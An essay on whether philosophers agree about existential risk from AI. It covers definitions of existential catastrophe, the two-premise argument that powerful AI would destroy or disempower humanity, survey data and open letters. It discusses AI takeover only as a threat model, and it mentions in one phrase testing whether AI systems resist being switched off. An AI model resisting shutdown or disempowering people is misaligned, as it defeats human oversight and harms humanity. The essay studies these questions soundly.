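# Do philosophers agree about existential risk from artificial intelligence?

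## What philosophers would have to agree on

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI systems will cause human extinction or damage humanity's prospects beyond recovery. Philosophers have shaped the debate about it from the beginning. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the main arguments, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini attribute this to the subject itself, which, unlike pandemics or nuclear weapons, raises questions in decision theory (the study of rational choice), ethics and the philosophy of mind. Whether philosophers agree that the risk is real depends on what counts as an existential risk, which claim about it they have to accept, which philosophers one asks, and how large a share of them has to accept it.

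### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Two definitions dominate the literature. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gave a shorter version in *The Precipice*, a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview. He defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as the chance of one happening. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), by his Oxford colleague Hilary Greaves, treats the two definitions as essentially equivalent, because a humanity that goes extinct also loses its potential.

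Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, counts not only extinction as an existential catastrophe, but also a collapse of civilisation from which humanity cannot recover and a dystopia from which it cannot escape. Greaves's example of such a collapse is a nuclear war that permanently leaves a small population at subsistence level. Her example of such a dystopia is a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to control the whole world permanently. An existential catastrophe could also result from harms that accumulate gradually.

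Greaves argues that "potential" should mean expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. She imagines a world dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humans die out, but with a 1% chance that someone overthrows it. If potential meant only the value of the best possible future, the takeover would not reduce it, because that future is still possible. Suppose a free future is worth 100 and a permanent dictatorship 0, and that the chance of a free future was 80% before the takeover. Expected value then falls from 80 to 1, which is clearly a catastrophe even though the dictatorship could still be overthrown.

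A definition of this kind contains a value judgement, so philosophers with different values could make the same forecast about AI and disagree about whether the outcome would be a catastrophe. Greaves notes that human extinction after an AI takeover need not be an existential catastrophe if the AI goes on to create large numbers of beings whose lives go well. Ord would likewise accept digital successors as humanity's heirs, provided they could realise the potential humans have now. Other philosophers may doubt that early extinction would be so bad, for instance because they give much more weight to preventing suffering than to adding happiness.

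Lesser disasters fall outside the definition, however terrible. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans and perhaps one person in ten worldwide, but civilisation did not collapse, as Ord points out in the Future of Life Institute interview. Disasters on that scale are usually called global catastrophic risks, a term that has no single precise definition, according to *Extinction of the human species* (2025). The harms that AI has already caused are smaller still. Bales and colleagues mention pedestrians killed by self-driving cars and fabricated images that spread misinformation. A philosopher can think these harms grave and want governments to act on them without taking a position on existential risk.

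### Five claims in one sentence

"AI is an existential threat" can mean at least five things:

1. An existential catastrophe caused by AI is possible.
2. The probability of such a catastrophe is too high to ignore.
3. Such a catastrophe is likely.
4. Reducing the risk deserves priority over other problems.
5. The risk justifies a given policy, such as a ban on building more capable systems.

Suppose one philosopher puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 30%, but both think society should study and try to reduce any risk of killing everyone that exceeds one in a thousand. Both would find the risk too high to ignore, since 1% is ten times that threshold and 30% is 300 times. With about eight billion people alive, 1% corresponds to 80 million expected deaths and 30% to 2.4 billion, not counting future generations.

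Whether the two philosophers agree that the catastrophe is likely depends on what "likely" means. If it means a chance of at least one in four, the philosopher who estimates 30% says yes and the one who estimates 1% says no. If it means a better than even chance, both say no. A newspaper could accurately report that the two agree AI is an existential threat, or that their estimates differ by a factor of thirty.

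A higher probability of catastrophe also doesn't settle what deserves priority. The philosopher who puts the risk at 1% might rank AI above every other problem because so many future lives are at stake, while the one who puts it at 30% might think that nobody knows how to lower the risk and prefer to spend money on malaria. Conclusions about policy require still more premises. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely can oppose a ban because they think it would only hand the lead to less careful developers.

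Academics have mostly disagreed about how likely a catastrophe is. Bales and colleagues found little consensus on the question in 2024. They describe a small, vocal group that expects human extinction by default (they cite Eliezer Yudkowsky). Others think catastrophe is unlikely but worth taking seriously, and a further group questions even that (they cite the philosopher David Thorstad). They advise readers to treat the arguments as attempts to show that the danger is plausible, not as proofs or grounds for near-certainty.

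A philosopher's answer can also depend on the period and the cause that the question specifies. A catastrophe by 2070 is less probable than a catastrophe at any time. Bales and colleagues consider only dangers that arise from the AI systems themselves, not from human error or malicious use. A philosopher who worries mainly that terrorists will use AI to design a pathogen might answer yes to a question that doesn't specify the cause and no to one about AI systems that escape human control.

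### The case for concern in two premises

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) state the argument behind these claims in two premises. The first is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and the second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. The second premise is better worded as "they will destroy or disempower humanity", because the definition of existential risk covers more than extinction.

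"Powerful" here refers to what a system can bring about in the world. As Bales and colleagues explain, the argument requires AI systems to be very good at tasks that help to gain power, but not to be conscious, to be persons, or to have beliefs and desires like a human's.

Hardly anyone holds either premise with certainty, so it helps to write the argument as a product:

P(catastrophe) = P(AI becomes extremely powerful) × P(it destroys or disempowers humanity, given that it becomes extremely powerful)

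Two philosophers can give the same estimate of existential risk from AI for opposite reasons. One might put the chance of extremely powerful AI at 2%, and the chance that such AI would cause an existential catastrophe at 50%. Another might reverse those figures, with a 50% chance of extremely powerful AI and a 2% chance that it would cause a catastrophe. Both put the overall risk at 1%, so a survey that collected only that figure would record them as agreeing. But if engineers built such a system, the first philosopher's estimate would rise to 50% and the second's to only 2%.

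The product also leaves out a step, because someone who thinks that some AI successors would be worthy heirs can accept that AI will take power from humans but deny that this would be a catastrophe. Most of the dispute is still about the two premises. Philosophers are better placed to judge the second, which depends more on what goals are and how they guide action, than the first, which is largely a forecast about technology.

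### Which group, and what share

Consensus here means that a large majority of a defined group agrees on one stated claim. Some philosophers require more, such as Aviezer Tucker, who holds that a consensus exists only where nobody dissents. Boaz Miller replies in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that a few scientists still deny that HIV causes AIDS, and that it would be odd to conclude that medicine has no consensus on this. He also calculates that if each of 100 people has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, independently of the rest, the chance that all 100 accept it is only about 0.6%, while the chance that more than 90 do is about 97%. Unanimity is therefore too strict a test for any large profession, but a bare majority is too weak, since a profession with 55% on one side is still divided.

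Miller also distinguishes believing a claim from accepting it. A group can accept a claim as its common position and defend it in public even though some members privately doubt it. In 1956, leading American geneticists issued a joint report on atomic radiation that concealed serious disagreements about safe doses, partly because they feared that physicists would take over the subject if geneticists appeared divided. A public statement by philosophers could hide doubts in the same way, and an anonymous poll is more likely to reveal them.

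Whether most philosophers agree can depend on which philosophers are counted. Suppose a profession has 1,000 philosophers, 50 of whom specialise in AI, and that 40 of the specialists and 380 of the other 950 think the risk is too high to ignore. Then 80% of the specialists hold this view, which looks like a consensus, but only 42% of all philosophers do.

Academic philosophers as a whole are the largest and most varied group, but most of them work on other things and may never have read the arguments. Philosophers of AI know the arguments, but people who already found the danger credible may have been more likely to enter the field, a selection effect that would make their views unrepresentative of philosophers in general. Philosophers who work for AI companies see the systems up close, but they are paid by the firms that build them. It is also unclear who counts as a philosopher. Yudkowsky,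 whom Bales and colleagues cite for the most pessimistic view, has never held an academic post in philosophy, so a count of academic philosophers would leave him out.

### When agreement is evidence

Even a real consensus may be weak evidence. People can agree because they share a bias, because agreement suits them, or by luck. Miller argues that agreement supports a claim when knowledge is the best explanation of the agreement, and he gives three conditions for this, all of which are matters of degree.

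The parties must mean the same thing by their terms and apply the same rules of evidence. Miller's example of failure is the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, where delegates agreed on a text whose key terms, such as "family planning", each side could interpret in its own way. Philosophers would fail in the same way if they all endorsed the sentence "AI is an existential threat" but each had a different one of the five claims in mind. They would not need to agree on everything. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about reality, but their consensus covers the mathematics they all use. Philosophers have no comparable shared method for predicting what an advanced AI system would try to do.

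The evidence must also be varied, and the different lines of evidence must appear to support the same conclusion. If a hundred followers repeat what their guru told them, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his word. Agreement among a hundred philosophers who came to worry about AI through Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) would be somewhat better evidence, since each could have rejected the argument, but any flaw in the book would affect them all. Agreement would count for more if some philosophers reasoned about goals in the abstract and others started from the observed behaviour of AI systems.

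Miller's remaining condition is social diversity. He imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, supported by several types of study, all funded by tobacco companies. The evidence looks varied, but the funding explains the agreement better than the truth of the claim does. A reassuring consensus among philosophers who work for AI companies would be suspect for the same reason, and so would an alarmed one among philosophers whose salaries come from donors worried about AI. Ties other than funding also matter. Bostrom, Ord and Greaves were all at Oxford when they wrote the works that define existential risk, and a small circle can pass on its assumptions without any bad faith.

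Not everyone accepts this last condition. Miller, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, reports the philosopher Jacob Stegenga's view that strict methods for assessing evidence can limit the influence of personal judgement, so that diversity is useful but not essential. That may be true for a drug tested in many clinical trials. But there is no settled procedure for weighing a philosophical argument about AI risk against a laboratory result, so conclusions depend heavily on personal judgement, and it matters more whose judgement it is.

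### The comparison with climate science

Climate science is an example of a field where consensus has been measured. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes searched a large database of scientific papers for "global climate change", sorted the abstracts by position, and found none that were sceptical. Polls of climate scientists have found very wide agreement that human activity is warming the planet. As Miller recounts, Oreskes also argued that the theory deserves trust because, among other merits, it has made successful predictions, survived attempts to refute it and drawn support from different types of evidence.

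Little of this carries over to philosophy. Climate abstracts usually report findings, but philosophers often publish to disagree, and may defend an argument as worth considering without accepting its conclusion. A count of papers on AI and extinction would also over-represent people who thought the topic worth writing about. Counting citations is no easier. Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman built an algorithm to detect consensus in citation networks, assuming that a scientist who cites a paper more likely than not agrees with it. Critics found that the clusters in these networks change when favourable citations are separated from hostile ones, and philosophers cite their opponents constantly. Above all, predictions of human extinction have no track record. Researchers can test parts of the argument, such as how fast AI systems improve or whether they resist being switched off, but not its conclusion.

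The remaining option is to poll philosophers directly. The social epistemologist Steve Fuller warns that respondents may understand a poll question in different ways, and that a pollster can raise or lower the apparent agreement by rewording it. He calls such agreement accidental, because each person may hold the view for private reasons. A pollster could make a poll of philosophers less open to his objection by specifying one of the five claims, defining a catastrophe and the date by which it would occur, and asking about each premise separately.

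## What surveys have asked philosophers about AI

A search found no representative poll of philosophers on existential risk from AI, only polls of people who work on AI or AI safety. For example, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. The nearest substitutes are a large survey of philosophers that covers machine minds but not AI risk, and an older poll about catastrophe in which only 20 respondents gave philosophy as their discipline.

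### The PhilPapers surveys

David Bourget of Western University and David Chalmers of New York University have surveyed philosophers twice through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing. In 2009, 931 philosophers from 99 departments answered 30 questions. In 2020, Bourget and Chalmers asked 100 questions, and 1,785 of the 7,685 people they invited (23%) completed the survey (*The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*).

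The invitations went to permanent staff of philosophy departments in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, and to philosophers in other countries only if they had published in English. More than half of the respondents, 1,004 people, worked in the United States. Four in five said they belonged to the analytic tradition, which dominates philosophy in English-speaking universities. The results therefore describe a large part of the profession rather than all of it.

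For the 2009 survey, PhilPapers looked for simple questions that respondents could answer by choosing between views, usually two. Bourget and Chalmers kept all 30 questions in 2020 and added 70 more after a long consultation. They took suggestions from PhilPapers editors and on social media, and the news site Daily Nous passed their request to the wider profession in *Input Sought on New Questions for Upcoming PhilPapers Survey of Philosophers*. They wanted questions that covered many areas of philosophy, suited a multiple-choice format and would be familiar to at least half of those invited. Everyone answered 40 main questions. According to PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, each of the other 60 went to a sixth of the respondents, and anyone could choose to answer the rest.

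None of the 100 questions concerns existential risk from AI. The selection rules made such a question unlikely. A probability of catastrophe is not a choice between named positions such as theism and atheism, and probably fewer than half of philosophers knew the arguments about AI in 2020. But the organisers did not apply the familiarity rule strictly. They included a question on the continuum hypothesis, a problem in set theory, and 632 of the 1,110 philosophers who saw it skipped it or said they did not know enough to answer.

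The PhilPapers survey's website lists only the 2009 and 2020 editions, and a search found no later one. The most recent results therefore predate ChatGPT by two years.

### Questions about machine minds

Three of the additional questions touch on AI. In one, respondents judged which kinds of thing, from adult humans to particles, have at least some conscious members. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* give the answers of 1,092 philosophers. 3.4% accepted or leaned towards the view that some current AI systems are conscious, and 82.4% rejected or leaned against it. For future AI systems, the figures were 39.2% and 26.8%, and about a third took neither side.

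Another question was about the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written messages by following a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. The answers are so good that Chinese speakers outside think they are writing to someone who understands Chinese. Searle concluded that nothing in the room understands Chinese, and that a computer doesn't understand anything merely by running a program. Of the 1,031 philosophers who answered, 67.1% said that the room doesn't understand and about 18% said that it does.

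The last of the three questions was whether a person would survive "mind uploading", in which a digital emulation replaces their brain. Among respondents, 54.2% chose "death" and 27.5% chose "survival".

The case for concern about AI rests on what AI systems can do, whether or not they are conscious, so these answers don't show that most philosophers are sceptical about AI in general or think it isn't dangerous.

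Searle's thought experiment illustrates this, because he stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a human's. If the room could also give perfect answers about computer security, a criminal who followed them would break into the same systems whether or not anything in the room understood the subject. A philosopher who says that the room doesn't understand can therefore believe that AI systems will become extremely capable. To conclude that these systems will be harmless, the philosopher would need a further premise, for instance that a system without understanding will always fail at some task essential for gaining power. The survey doesn't show how many philosophers would accept that premise.

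The answers about consciousness are more relevant to what would count as a catastrophe. Ord and Greaves both allow that a future with only digital successors could be valuable. Someone who thinks no AI system could ever be conscious will probably deny this, because a world of only AI systems would then contain nobody whose life could go well, while someone who expects conscious AI systems can leave the matter open. The split of 39.2% to 26.8% suggests that philosophers would disagree about whether AI replacing humans would be a catastrophe, even if they agreed that it would happen. We learn less from the answers about uploading, because a philosopher can think that uploading kills the original person but that the copy's life is worth just as much.

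"Current AI systems" also meant those of autumn 2020. Philosophers rarely change their minds about the traditional questions. Among people who answered both surveys, support for most positions shifted by less than two percentage points in eleven years. But AI has changed far more since 2020 than the problem of free will did in those eleven years, so the answers about AI may not have been as stable.

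### How much philosophers usually agree

A poll on AI risk would be hard to interpret without knowing how much philosophers agree about other things. The most popular answer to any of the 40 main questions, with 79.5% support, was non-sceptical realism, the view that there is an external world and we can know about it. On one of the additional questions, 81.7% said that first-trimester abortion is permissible when there are no special circumstances.

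Philosophers rarely agree as widely as the 82.4% who denied that current AI systems are conscious. Apart from a question that asked respondents to rate several philosophical methods separately, only four of the main questions had an answer that reached 70%. One of these answers was realism about the external world. The others were that some knowledge is independent of experience (72.8%), that scientific theories can be taken at face value as descriptions of reality (72.4%), and that one should not plug into a machine that supplies only pleasant experiences (76.9%).

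Philosophers are divided on other questions, such as what makes actions right. The survey offered three families of theory, and some respondents chose more than one. Of the respondents, 37.0% chose virtue ethics, which starts from good character; 32.1% chose deontology, which starts from duties; and 30.6% chose consequentialism, which looks only at outcomes.

Philosophers were similarly split on Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor has already put a thousand dollars in a transparent box, and put a million in an opaque box only if it predicted that you would take the opaque box alone. 39.0% of philosophers would take both boxes, 31.2% would take only the opaque one, and the rest gave some other answer. Philosophers draw on ethics and decision theory, among other fields, when they argue about AI risk, so training in the same fields does not guarantee that they will agree.

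These percentages leave out everyone who skipped a question or wasn't familiar enough with it. For Newcomb's problem, that was 714 of the 1,785 respondents. Counting them lowers support for taking both boxes from 39.0% to 23.4%. Whether to count such people could matter even more in a poll about AI risk. Suppose that 1,000 of 1,785 philosophers said they didn't know the arguments well enough, and that 550 of the remaining 785 thought the risk too high to ignore. A newspaper could report that 70% of philosophers with an opinion were worried, or that 31% of all the philosophers polled were.

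The published figures also combine people who accept a view with people who only lean towards it, so a philosopher who thinks a claim slightly more likely than not counts the same as one who is certain of it. If 60% endorsed a claim about AI risk in this sense, it would have about as much support as compatibilism (59.2%), the still-disputed view that we can have free will even if earlier events determine everything we do.

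Bourget and Chalmers think that a survey can serve future historians and correct mistaken claims about which views are popular. It could also indicate which views are true if philosophy tended to converge on the truth, but they consider it unclear whether it does, so they don't claim that their results are a guide to the truth. The respondents are more confident about their subject. When asked how much philosophical knowledge there is, 56.2% said "a lot" and 3.6% said "none".

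### Specialists and other philosophers

Surveying only philosophers who work on AI, instead of philosophers in general, would be risky because specialists' views can differ greatly from those of other philosophers. In the PhilPapers data, 78% of philosophers of religion who chose between theism and atheism were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Similarly, 74% of specialists said that a designer explains why the laws of physics permit life, compared with 13% of other philosophers.

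Specialists might believe in God more often because they know the arguments better. They might also have chosen the field because they already believed. If prior belief were the whole explanation, theists would have to be about 17 times as likely as atheists to specialise in the philosophy of religion. That is a large difference but not an absurd one, given how much the subject matters to religious people.

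The second explanation is less convincing in decision theory. Among those who picked a side on Newcomb's problem, 23% of decision theorists would take only the opaque box, compared with 46% of others. Probably few students took up decision theory because they already wanted both boxes. More likely, their training changed their minds, either because it taught them something or because most of their teachers favored taking both. Bourget and Chalmers note that they can't tell from their data which way the influence runs in any field, or whether specialists are closer to the truth.

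A poll of philosophers of AI could suffer from the same selection effect. If half of all philosophers take the risk seriously, and they are four times as likely as the others to specialise in it, then 80% of the specialists will take it seriously, even if studying it has never changed anyone's mind. Selection could also have the opposite effect, because philosophers irritated by talk of superintelligence may enter the field to refute it, although this seems a weaker motive for a career than fear of a catastrophe.

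Specialists in neighbouring fields lean different ways on AI. Philosophers of cognitive science were about twice as likely as other philosophers to say that the Chinese room understands (40% against 19%, among those who took a side). Philosophers of mind were even less likely than their colleagues to think that some current AI systems are conscious (0.9% against 4.3%). The result of a poll of "the experts on AI" would therefore depend on which of these groups the pollster chose.

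The 2020 survey did not list philosophy of AI as a specialisation. The closest was philosophy of computing and information, and only about 25 people with that speciality answered any one main question. Nineteen of them answered the question about consciousness, and eleven thought that some future AI systems will be conscious. That is 58%, compared with 39% of all respondents, but in such a small group the difference may well be due to chance.

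### The philosophers who did not reply

Even on the questions it did ask, the 2020 survey has no answers from 5,900 of the 7,685 people it invited. How much this could matter is easy to calculate. Let r be the response rate, s the share of respondents who accept a claim, and u the share of non-respondents who would accept it. Then:

share of the whole group = r × s + (1 − r) × u

If Bourget and Chalmers had asked whether the risk from AI is too high to ignore and 80% of their respondents had said yes, that would have been 1,428 of the 7,685 people invited. The share of the whole group who agreed could then have been anywhere from about 19%, if none of the non-respondents agreed, to about 95%, if all of them did. For a majority of the whole group to agree, at least 41% of the non-respondents would have to. An 80% result would guarantee a majority, whatever the non-respondents thought, only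 if more than 62.5% of those invited had replied.

Bourget and Chalmers had a database of nearly everyone they invited, so they could compare respondents with the whole group by field, region and gender. Specialists in metaphysics, epistemology and related areas were overrepresented by about half, and women were underrepresented by about a quarter. When they reweighted the answers for field and gender, few results moved by more than three percentage points. The largest change was a drop of almost ten points in support for the view that contradictions can never be true. The share who thought that some future AI systems will be conscious fell from about 38% to 35%, with people who gave no opinion included in the total.

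Reweighting can correct only for characteristics that the organisers know. They could look up a philosopher's field, for example, but not how worried that philosopher is about AI. Opinions about AI would probably have little effect on who replies to a general survey of 100 questions, but they could have a large effect on who replies to a poll about AI risk. People who care about the subject have more reason to answer, and people who think the question silly may refuse on principle.

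Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in a large poll of AI researchers after reading the questions. He objected that their framing promoted the idea of an existential threat, as Scientific American reported in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

### The poll of 2012–13

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom polled four groups about the arrival of advanced AI and its effects (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). One group was 88 participants in a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most of them did theoretical work, and many were critical of claims that AI would progress easily. Another was 111 people who attended two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities. The other two were about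 250 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and the 100 most cited living authors in AI. Of the 549 people polled, 170 replied.

The questionnaire defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a system that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents had to assume that such a system will exist at some point, and divide 100% between five possible long-run effects on humanity. The worst was labelled "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The table gives the response rate for each group and the average probability its members assigned to each outcome.

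| Group | Replies | Extremely good | On balance good | More or less neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| Most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
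| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

The 18% for existential catastrophe became the poll's best-known result, but the news site Naked Security's *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an ‘existential threat’* misreported it as the share of experts who believe that AI will threaten humanity's existence. Müller and Bostrom state that the figures are means, so 18% is the average probability that respondents gave. Ten respondents would produce that average if all of them answered 18%, with none thinking a catastrophe likely. They would also produce it if eight answered 2.5% and the two who thought a catastrophe likely answered 80%. Müller and Bostrom give no median or spread for this question, so readers cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

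Naked Security also wrote that the researchers had surveyed 550 experts, which is roughly the number they had invited. It then argued that even if every non-respondent were an optimist, one in twenty leading researchers would still expect to bring about "the end of days". The arithmetic is roughly right, since 31% of 18% is about 5.6%, but the 18% was not a share of people, so the calculation doesn't show how many researchers expect that outcome.

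The overall average also depends heavily on who was in the sample. The AGI participants supplied 42% of the replies and gave the highest probability of catastrophe, so they account for about 60% of the average. If each of the four groups had counted equally, the average would have been 14%. Müller and Bostrom note that the two more theoretical groups gave higher probabilities (18% and 24%) than the two technical ones (6% and 8%). This could mean that people who think about AI in the abstract see dangers that engineers overlook, or that they worry about systems that engineers know to be far off. However, most of the AGI participants did technical work, so the labels don't cleanly separate philosophers from engineers.

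The 18% for the Thessaloniki group can't be read as the opinion of philosophers. Only 20 of the 170 respondents named philosophy as their main discipline, while 107 named computer science, and the article breaks the answers down by group, not by discipline. Even if all 20 philosophers had belonged to the Thessaloniki group, they would have made up less than half of its 43 respondents.

Respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, so 18% is not an estimate of the overall risk. It is closer to an estimate for the second premise of the case for concern, that extremely powerful AI would destroy or disempower humanity. It does not match that premise exactly, because a system that does most jobs as well as a typical person might still be far too weak to disempower humanity. The question also covered every kind of long-run harm, including deliberate misuse by humans.

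The Thessaloniki group also answered questions about the first premise. Its median respondent gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence would exist by 2048, and a 60% chance that it would lead within 30 years to systems that greatly surpass every human in most professions. The corresponding answers in the AGI groups were 2040 and 90%. The more philosophical group thus expected extremely powerful AI later and was somewhat less worried about what would follow.

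The people who replied were probably not typical. Only seven of the 170 said that there would never be an even chance of high-level machine intelligence. Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher best known for arguing that AI research rested on false assumptions about the mind, had given a keynote lecture in Thessaloniki but refused to fill in the form. He called it biased and wrote that "any discussion of imminent super-intelligence is misguided". Respondents also knew from the invitation that Bostrom would use their answers in his forthcoming book *Superintelligence*, and those in the two conference groups had attended events that Müller and Bostrom organised.

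To find out what the non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random from the Thessaloniki group and the most cited authors and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. Their forecasts did not suggest that non-respondents expected high-level machine intelligence to arrive later, but three people are too few to be conclusive, and the comparison did not cover the probability of catastrophe. For the Thessaloniki group, the average across all 88 people could again fall within a wide range, from about 9% if the 45 non-respondents would all have answered 0% to about 60% if they would all have answered 100%.

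Müller and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with some caution, and said they wanted to gauge perceptions rather than produce well-founded predictions. Even as a record of perceptions, the poll is now mostly of historical interest, because its respondents were imagining a kind of system that nobody had come close to building and that philosophers today can use when forming their views.

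### What an adequate poll would ask

A better poll would begin with a random sample. It would invite fewer people and follow up with them more persistently, because the bounds on the result depend on the response rate, not the number of replies. Suppose a pollster picked 400 philosophers at random and persuaded 280 of them (70%) to reply, and 80% of these accepted some claim. The share among all 400 would then have to lie between 56% and 86%. Even with a sampling error of about five percentage points, this would be a much stronger result than 80% agreement among the 1,785 people who answered the PhilPapers survey. Bourget and Chalmers emailed each person up to three times and got a 23% response rate, so reaching 70% would probably require paying respondents or telephoning them.

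The questionnaire could be short:

1. How much have you read about existential risk from AI?
2. How likely is it that by 2100 there will be AI systems far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks?
3. If there are such systems by 2100, how likely is it that AI will cause human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential, by 2200?
4. How much of that probability comes from AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended, and how much from people who misuse them?
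5. If conscious AI systems with good lives replaced humanity, would that be a catastrophe?
6. Should reducing the risk from AI have the same priority for governments as preventing nuclear war?

Questions 2 and 3 each cover one of the two premises of the case for concern. Question 5 would show how much of the disagreement is about values. Question 1 would let readers see whether people who know the arguments answer differently, without excluding everyone else from the results.

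Every question would also need an option for people who reject it. Bourget and Chalmers concede in *Editors' thoughts* that the answers they offered were often neither exclusive nor exhaustive, which was one of the most common complaints about the 2020 survey. Someone with Dreyfus's views should be able to tick "this question rests on a mistake" and say what the mistake is. Dreyfus was one of the most prominent philosophers invited, but he refused to take part, so his opinion wasn't counted.

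Dietterich's complaint about framing is harder to meet, since any question about extinction brings extinction to mind. A pollster could at least measure the effect. A random half of the sample could estimate the probability that humanity will come through the development of AI without a catastrophe, and the other half the probability that it won't. If the average estimates from the two halves did not add up to roughly 100%, the wording would be affecting the answers. The pollster should also publish the whole distribution of answers, including how many people gave more than 1%, 10% and 50%, because an average doesn't show how widely the answers vary.

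A random sample of 400 philosophers would include only a handful who work on AI, so that group would need a separate sample. Researchers should ask them what they thought about the risk before they entered the field and who pays for their research. If most were already worried when they started, their agreement would mainly reflect who chose the subject. If many had begun as sceptics and changed their minds, their agreement would be better evidence that the arguments persuade people who study them, although people do not always remember their earlier opinions accurately.

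## Signed statements, funding and jobs as signs of agreement

Without a representative poll, the most visible evidence of philosophers' views on AI risk is the open letters some have signed. The letters ask for different things, so a person can consistently sign one and refuse another. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he signed two of the three best-known letters and declined the other, which he considered deeply flawed.

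### The statement on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a signed one-sentence statement. It calls for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI "a global priority", together with other threats to whole societies, such as nuclear war and pandemics.

Anyone who signs the statement accepts that AI could cause human extinction and that the danger is too great to ignore. They don't have to think extinction is likely, so a philosopher who puts the chance at 1% could sign. So could one who worries only about deliberate misuse, since the statement doesn't specify a cause. It also leaves open whether AI matters more than poverty, and what anyone should do about the risk. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed, and their companies have kept building more capable systems.

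At least 25 of the listed signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* have "philosophy" in their title. They include Chalmers, Greaves, Daniel Dennett of Tufts, Peter Railton of Michigan, Andy Clark of Sussex and David Wallace of Pittsburgh. Peter Singer, William MacAskill, Toby Ord, Huw Price and Simon Goldstein signed under titles that don't mention philosophy, which brings the total number of philosophers to about 30.

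These philosophers are a fairly varied group. Chalmers and Dennett disagreed about consciousness for decades, so a shared theory of the mind can't explain why both signed. Wallace is a philosopher of physics, and Railton and Singer work on ethics. Other signatories teach in Spain, France, the Netherlands, Canada and Hong Kong. Worry about AI is therefore not limited to a few philosophers at Oxford.

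The Center claimed more than this in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), where it described the coalition of signatories as "establishing" the risk of extinction as one of the world's most important problems. The Center confirmed by email or personal contact that the signatories were genuine, but a genuine signature shows only that the signatory endorses the statement. Other academics, including the linguist Emily Bender, rejected it, and AIwire's *AI Researchers Issue Warning* (2023) covered her public attack.

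### Letters that ask for a policy

Two months earlier, on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, had published a longer letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) calls on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, for at least six months. It calls on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies can't arrange this quickly.

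A philosopher who signs this letter endorses a policy but commits to very little about extinction, which the letter never mentions. It raises the possibility that humans will lose control of their civilisation, but it also warns of propaganda and the automation of fulfilling jobs, so someone concerned only about propaganda could sign it. Its first footnote cites both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a paper that Bender co-wrote on the dangers of large language models, although Bostrom and Bender have very different worries.

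The institute lists about a hundred of the most prominent signatories. Two of them, Huw Price and Steve Petersen of Niagara University, have philosophy in their titles. Both also signed the statement on extinction, so adding up the philosophers on the two lists would count them twice. In its answers to common questions about the letter (2023), the institute conceded that not all signatories fully agreed with the letter and that someone had maliciously added false names before the official release.

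The Future of Life Institute released its other well-known statement, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until a "broad scientific consensus" holds that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Here too, signatories commit themselves to a policy. The introduction mentions possible human extinction, but also economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties, so signatories may want the ban for quite different reasons.

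The signatories don't even agree that the proposal is a ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the most prominent signatories, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described the same sentence as an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Miller found this problem in the Cairo text on population.

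Critics asked the signatories what the prohibition would involve. According to Mowshowitz, the policy writer Dean Ball objected that enforcing it would require a global body with dangerous powers, and that a realistic version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". This is a good defence of campaigning with vague statements, but it also means that the signatures don't show which specific policy the signatories would accept.

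The condition for lifting the prohibition has the same difficulty, because the statement doesn't specify which scientists must agree, how large a majority would count as a broad consensus, or whether philosophers would have a say. If consensus required unanimity, a few sceptics could keep the prohibition in force forever. If a bare majority of AI researchers were enough, the companies that employ many of them could strongly influence the result.

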